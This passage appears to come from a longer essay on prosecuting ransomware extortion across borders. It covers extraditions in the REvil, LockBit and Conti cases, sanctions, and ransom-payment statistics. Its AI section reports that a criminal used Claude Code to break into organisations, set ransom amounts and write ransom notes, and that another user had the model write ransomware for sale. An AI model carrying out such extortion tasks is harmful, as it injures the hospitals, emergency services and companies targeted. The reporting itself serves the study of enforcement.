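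The LockBit gang leased its ransomware to other criminals, known as affiliates, who carried out the attacks. When American, British and other authorities broke into its operation in February 2024, they found that it had kept stolen data that it had promised paying victims it would delete. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), by Coveware, a company that advises extortion victims, describes the discovery. Gangs that work like businesses also keep records, so one seized server may expose many affiliates.

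Once prosecutors identify a suspect, they can charge him secretly or publicly. A secret charge is better for catching someone who might travel, because he won't know to stay at home. A public charge makes more sense when he seems out of reach, since it at least warns others not to deal with him.

### Four men sent to the United States

In July 2021 an attack on Kaseya, a Florida software company, compromised up to 1,500 organisations, according to SC Media's *US jails REvil ransomware affiliate for 2021 Kaseya attack*. The next month American prosecutors obtained an indictment against Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a young Ukrainian affiliate of REvil, a gang organised much like LockBit. The Justice Department's *Sodinokibi/REvil Ransomware Defendant Extradited to United States and Arraigned in Texas* gives the charges. Ukraine's constitution forbids extraditing Ukrainian citizens, so he was fairly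 safe at home, but police arrested him late in 2021 when he tried to cross into Poland, as Computer Weekly reported.

Vasinskyi pleaded guilty in Texas. The Justice Department's *Sodinokibi/REvil Affiliate Sentenced for Role in $700M Ransomware Scheme* records that he was sentenced to 13 years and seven months and ordered to pay more than $16 million for his part in over 2,500 attacks. The charges included damaging protected computers, an offence under the hacking statute that prosecutors had used against Aleksey Ivanov. American jurisdiction therefore depended on where the damage occurred, and prosecutors did not have to show where Vasinskyi was during the attacks.

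The case against Rostislav Panev also depended on effects. Prosecutors accuse Panev, a Russian and Israeli citizen, of writing software for LockBit from 2019 until the police operation. The gang attacked more than 2,500 victims, 1,800 of them in the United States (Paganini, 2025, *LockBit ransomware developer Rostislav Panev was extradited from Israel to the U.S*). Israeli police arrested Panev in August 2024 at the request of the United States. Investigators searching his computer found login details for a store of LockBit's source code and messages exchanged with Dmitry Khoroshev, the gang's alleged leader (SC Media, *US extradites alleged LockBit developer*). Israel extradited Panev in March 2025, although he was an Israeli citizen. He faced 40 charges, according to The Record's *Alleged Russian LockBit developer extradited from Israel, appears in New Jersey court*.

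American prosecutors publicly charged Khoroshev, a Russian, in May 2024, but nobody has arrested him. The legal basis for trying him is the same as for Panev, and the evidence may be better now that investigators have Panev's computer. Panev, unlike Khoroshev, was in a country that would arrest him.

The third man, Oleksii Lytvynenko, is a Ukrainian who fled to Ireland after the Russian invasion and received temporary protection there in 2022. Prosecutors accused him of working with Conti, a gang that had attacked more than 1,000 victims. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Extradited from Ireland in Connection with Conti Ransomware* connects the case to the court in Tennessee through victims in its district. Two had paid more than $500,000, and Conti had published data stolen from a third.

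Irish police arrested Lytvynenko in July 2023. He argued that extradition would violate his right to a fair trial, according to SecurityWeek, but he lost an appeal and Ireland sent him to Tennessee in October 2025. In June 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. He admitted holding data stolen from eight American victims and four abroad, and working on code for delivering malicious software. He faced up to 20 years in prison and was due to be sentenced on 10 September (Justice Department, *Ukrainian National Pleads Guilty to Wire Fraud Conspiracy*).

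Prosecutors also alleged that Lytvynenko kept committing cybercrime until days before his arrest in Ireland. If so, Ireland had its own claim to jurisdiction over that conduct, because he was in Cork at the time. Arnell and Faturoti would have wanted an Irish trial, at least for the later acts, but Ireland granted the American request and extradited him to the United States, where victims had suffered harm. Conti had also attacked victims in about 30 other countries, many of which could have made the same kind of claim.

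In the latest case, Italy extradited Roman Khlynovskiy, a Kazakh national, to face charges over the extortion of American hospitals and schools. Otto (2026), in *Alleged ransomware group member extradited from Italy to face US charges*, reported in November that prosecutors had also charged him under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. If he acted from abroad, as seems likely, the prosecutors evidently think this law covers people outside the United States. That is encouraging for victims of sexual deepfakes. But the extortion of hospitals and schools was already reason enough to extradite him, and two governments might not go to the same trouble over deepfakes of one woman.

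| Suspect | Ground for American jurisdiction | Where he was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaroslav Vasinskyi, REvil | Damage to American companies' computers | Crossing from Ukraine into Poland | Sentenced to 13 years and seven months |
| Rostislav Panev, LockBit | Harm to about 1,800 American victims | Israel | Extradited in March 2025 on 40 charges |
| Oleksii Lytvynenko, Conti | Harm in Tennessee and most other states | Ireland | Pleaded guilty in June 2026 |
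| Roman Khlynovskiy | Harm to American hospitals and schools | Italy | Extradited by November 2026 |
| Dmitry Khoroshev, LockBit | Harm to about 1,800 American victims | Not in custody | Charged in May 2024, not arrested |

Prosecutors could bring all five charges under the effects doctrine without relying on anyone's nationality. Citizenship did affect whether the police could catch the suspect. Three of the four extradited men were foreigners in the country that handed them over, so rules against extraditing nationals did not protect them. The fourth, Panev, was an Israeli citizen whom Israel was willing to extradite.

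### Sanctions, seizures and recovered money

Governments can act against suspects like Khoroshev without having them in custody. The US Treasury can impose sanctions, which freeze any property a person has within American reach and forbid Americans to do business with that person. According to SC Media, the Treasury sanctioned Vasinskyi and Yevgeniy Polyanin, a Russian affiliate of REvil, about three years before Vasinskyi was sentenced. Sanctions also make it legally risky to pay a ransom to a sanctioned person, although a victim dealing with a nickname on Tor may not know who will get the money.

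Governments have increasingly sanctioned the companies that gangs rely on. In 2025 the targets included Zservers, a hosting provider linked to LockBit, and Media Land, a Russian host known for serving cybercriminals. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) treats these companies as better targets than individual gangs because many gangs use the same ones. Chainalysis, which sells cryptocurrency-tracing software, thinks such measures have raised attackers' costs but concedes that they have not greatly reduced the number of attacks.

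Police can seize servers without arresting their users if the country hosting the servers cooperates. In May 2025 Europol, the FBI and several national forces did this in Operation Endgame, which targeted malicious software that ransomware gangs use to get into networks. In October 2026 police dismantled KillSec, a gang allegedly led by a 16-year-old, which they linked to about 1,000 suspected attacks. They seized its servers, its dark-web site and 110 terabytes of stolen data (Lacsina, in *Police dismantle ransomware gang allegedly run by a 16-year-old*).

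How much ransom money enforcement has recovered is harder to assess. The American Justice Department's cybercrime section has obtained court orders returning more than $350 million to victims since 2020, but that total includes every kind of case the section handles. For comparison, American financial firms reported about $734 million in ransomware payments for 2024 alone.

### Have the payments fallen?

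The two main counts of ransom payments both show a large drop in 2024:

| Year | Chainalysis, worldwide | FinCEN, reported by American firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.1 billion, first estimate | $1.1 billion |
| 2024 | $813 million, later raised to $892 million | $734 million |
| 2025 | $820 million, first estimate | Outside the study |

The drop followed police operations against the BlackCat gang in December 2023 and the LockBit gang two months later. These gangs had brought in more money than any others in FinCEN's reports for 2022 to 2024, about $395 million and $252 million respectively. The timing suggests that the operations helped. However, reported incidents fell by only 2 per cent, from 1,512 to 1,476, so attackers seem to have lost income without losing much of their ability to attack.

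Whether ransomware payments fell again in 2025 depends on which estimates one compares. Chainalysis reported an 8 per cent decline by comparing its first estimate for 2025 with its revised estimate for 2024. But estimates tend to rise as researchers identify more criminal wallets. ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* notes that Chainalysis had raised its figure for 2022 by 24 per cent. The first estimates were $813 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025, which suggests that payments were flat. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million.

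Neither count is complete. Companies that trace cryptocurrency report only payments they can attribute with great confidence, so their totals are probably too low (Marrinan, 2026, *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*). FinCEN's figures miss payments that firms don't notice or report, but they can also be too high because they include attempted payments and transfers between accounts. That may be why a count of American reports matched a worldwide estimate in 2023. The two sources differ even more on the typical ransom. For 2024, FinCEN found a median payment of $155,257 and Chainalysis found one of $12,738.

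The evidence on how many victims pay is also mixed. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports Chainalysis's payment rates as 78.9 per cent in 2022, 72.2 per cent in 2023, about 63 per cent in 2024 and about 28 per cent in 2025. The 2025 drop is partly due to a 50 per cent rise in the number of victims that gangs claimed on their websites. Some of those claims were false, since gangs reposted old victims or copied one another's, which makes the payment rate look lower.

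Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* reports that 23 per cent of victims in Coveware's cases paid in the third quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, Coveware reported a new record low, including a rate of 15 per cent among victims whose data the attackers had stolen but not locked. Yet Sophos (2026), a security company, found that 48 per cent of victims with locked data paid, close to its average for the previous four years. Both companies may be right about the victims they counted, because someone who cannot open their own files has more reason to pay than someone who is only trying to prevent a leak.

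Some victims may not know that they paid. In November 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of RansomwareHelp, a Florida company that advertised that it could unlock files without paying the attackers. *CTO of 'RansomwareHelp' Indicted for Wire Fraud* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the FBI posed as both a victim and a gang, and found that the company was secretly buying the key from the attackers and charging its customers more. If the charge is true, those customers would have told any survey that they had refused to pay.

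Chainalysis credits the fall in payments to better preparation by companies and pressure from regulators, as well as police action. The LockBit operation may also have helped by proving that criminals do not necessarily delete data after a victim pays. Coveware describes a similar case from June 2026, in which someone reportedly paid a gang to delete data stolen through the software company Klue, but a second gang turned out to have samples of it. If victims learn from such cases that paying achieves little, they will be less likely to pay any gang, including those that no police force has found.

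Breaking up large gangs has also had a drawback, because the remaining offenders are more scattered. By 2025 some analysts were tracking as many as 85 active extortion groups. Corsin Camichel, who runs a site that monitors them, told Chainalysis that disrupting one group no longer guarantees a wider effect. "Lone wolves" were the largest category in Coveware's cases for the second quarter of 2026, at 17 per cent. A lone wolf is harder to find than a member of LockBit because he has no affiliates to betray him and no shared server holding colleagues' messages. He also has more in common with the operator in Case B.

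### Extortion with the help of AI

AI makes it easier for one person to do the work of a gang. In August 2025 the *Threat Intelligence Report* from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, described a criminal who had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and demand money for not publishing it. The report estimated that the operation had affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent helped with the break-ins, studied the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

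Because Anthropic hosted the model, it had the criminal's instructions and a record of what the agent had done. It banned the accounts and shared technical clues with partners, but its report did not name the criminal or mention an arrest.

The same report described a person in the United Kingdom who used Claude to write ransomware and sold it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently could not have written the encryption without the model. The conduct test would have been useful here from the start, because Anthropic had worked out the seller's country. Anthropic reported banning the account and improving its detection of malicious software, but did not mention contacting the British police. A ban would not stop the seller from using another company's model or downloading one.

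Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data from companies and threatens to leak it. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to force the company to pay. They also stole victims' credentials for AI services, and one attacker used a stolen credential to run further attacks for about three weeks. As in Case A, the AI provider's records at first pointed to an innocent customer.

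Anthropic's investigators still learned a good deal about some of the attackers. One French-speaking operator had exposed the network address of a server used in the attacks. The investigators linked this person to three online nicknames and to a shop for stolen payment cards whose web address imitated that of the French national police. These leads might help French detectives, but prosecutors cannot bring charges unless somebody identifies the person behind the nicknames. Anthropic banned the accounts and contacted authorities and victims, and its description of the group mentions no arrests.

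The closest identification in the September report came from a spying case. Anthropic concluded that two members of a Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and that one of them was interviewing for a job at a security company. It probably learned this from their use of Claude, which would mean that people can reveal who they are through their use of a hosted model even when they hide their network address. Identifying the students would not have put them within reach of foreign prosecutors, because China does not extradite its citizens.

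The FBI has also been investigating ShinyHunters. In October 2026, *Canadian ransomware negotiator arrested on federal charges amid FBI hacking probe* (Betz, 2026) reported the arrest in Pennsylvania of Edward Dubrovsky, a Canadian cybersecurity executive, on charges related to extortion. The reported charges did not concern AI. Because he was already in the United States, prosecutors did not have to ask another government to extradite him.

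The clearest case of people in custody for extortion involving AI comes from Ukraine. In November 2026, Ukrainian police announced the arrest of four suspected members of a ransomware gang that had taken more than $40.5 million from at least 28 companies. The gang phoned employees using AI-generated voices and pretended to be their companies' technical support, according to *Ukraine and FBI Arrest Four Ransomware Suspects Who Posed as IT Support* (Faisal, 2026). Ukrainian officers, who had worked with the FBI for two years, searched 66 places and seized computers, phones and bank cards. The suspects face up to 15 years in prison under Ukrainian law.

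Supporters of the conduct test want this result. The companies were in several countries, but the police who could reach the suspects made the arrests, and the United States contributed to the investigation instead of requesting extradition. The case also suggests that AI need not make extortion harder to prosecute, because the gang still had to collect its money and keep its equipment somewhere.

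### Whom the figures leave out

All eight of these arrests outside the United States depended on the country where the police found the suspect. Poland, Israel, Ireland and Italy each handed over one man, and Ukraine arrested four people itself. This was almost inevitable, since the FBI cannot lawfully arrest people abroad on its own. A refusal seldom produces an arrest to report, so these cases do not show that most governments cooperate.

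The published cases also overrepresent successful investigations, because prosecutors announce charges against people they have identified, while nobody announces that an investigation ended at a relay. An attack that the victim never reports to the police isn't even recorded as a failure. A list of ransomware defendants therefore cannot show what proportion of attackers get caught.

Comparing convictions with attacks does not show what enforcement has achieved. The Justice Department counts more than 180 convictions by its cybercrime section since 2020, for hacking, fraud and intellectual property crimes together, while American firms reported 4,194 ransomware incidents from 2022 to 2024. Convictions are far fewer, but one person can account for many attacks, as Vasinskyi did for more than 2,500. Conversely, an attack may involve a developer, an affiliate and someone who sold access to the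 network, and a conviction may remove only one of them.

The records of AI companies have a different gap, because they count accounts rather than offenders. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that it later analysed for misuse connected with hacking. It banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). One person can open several accounts, and a company can ban an account without learning the user's real name. The figures also exclude people who used downloaded models, since no company could ban them.

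Ransomware investigators, however, had been finding people for years without any AI company's logs. In Case B, they could have used the methods that work on gangs if the operator had wanted money, but he only posted the pictures, so they have no payment to follow.
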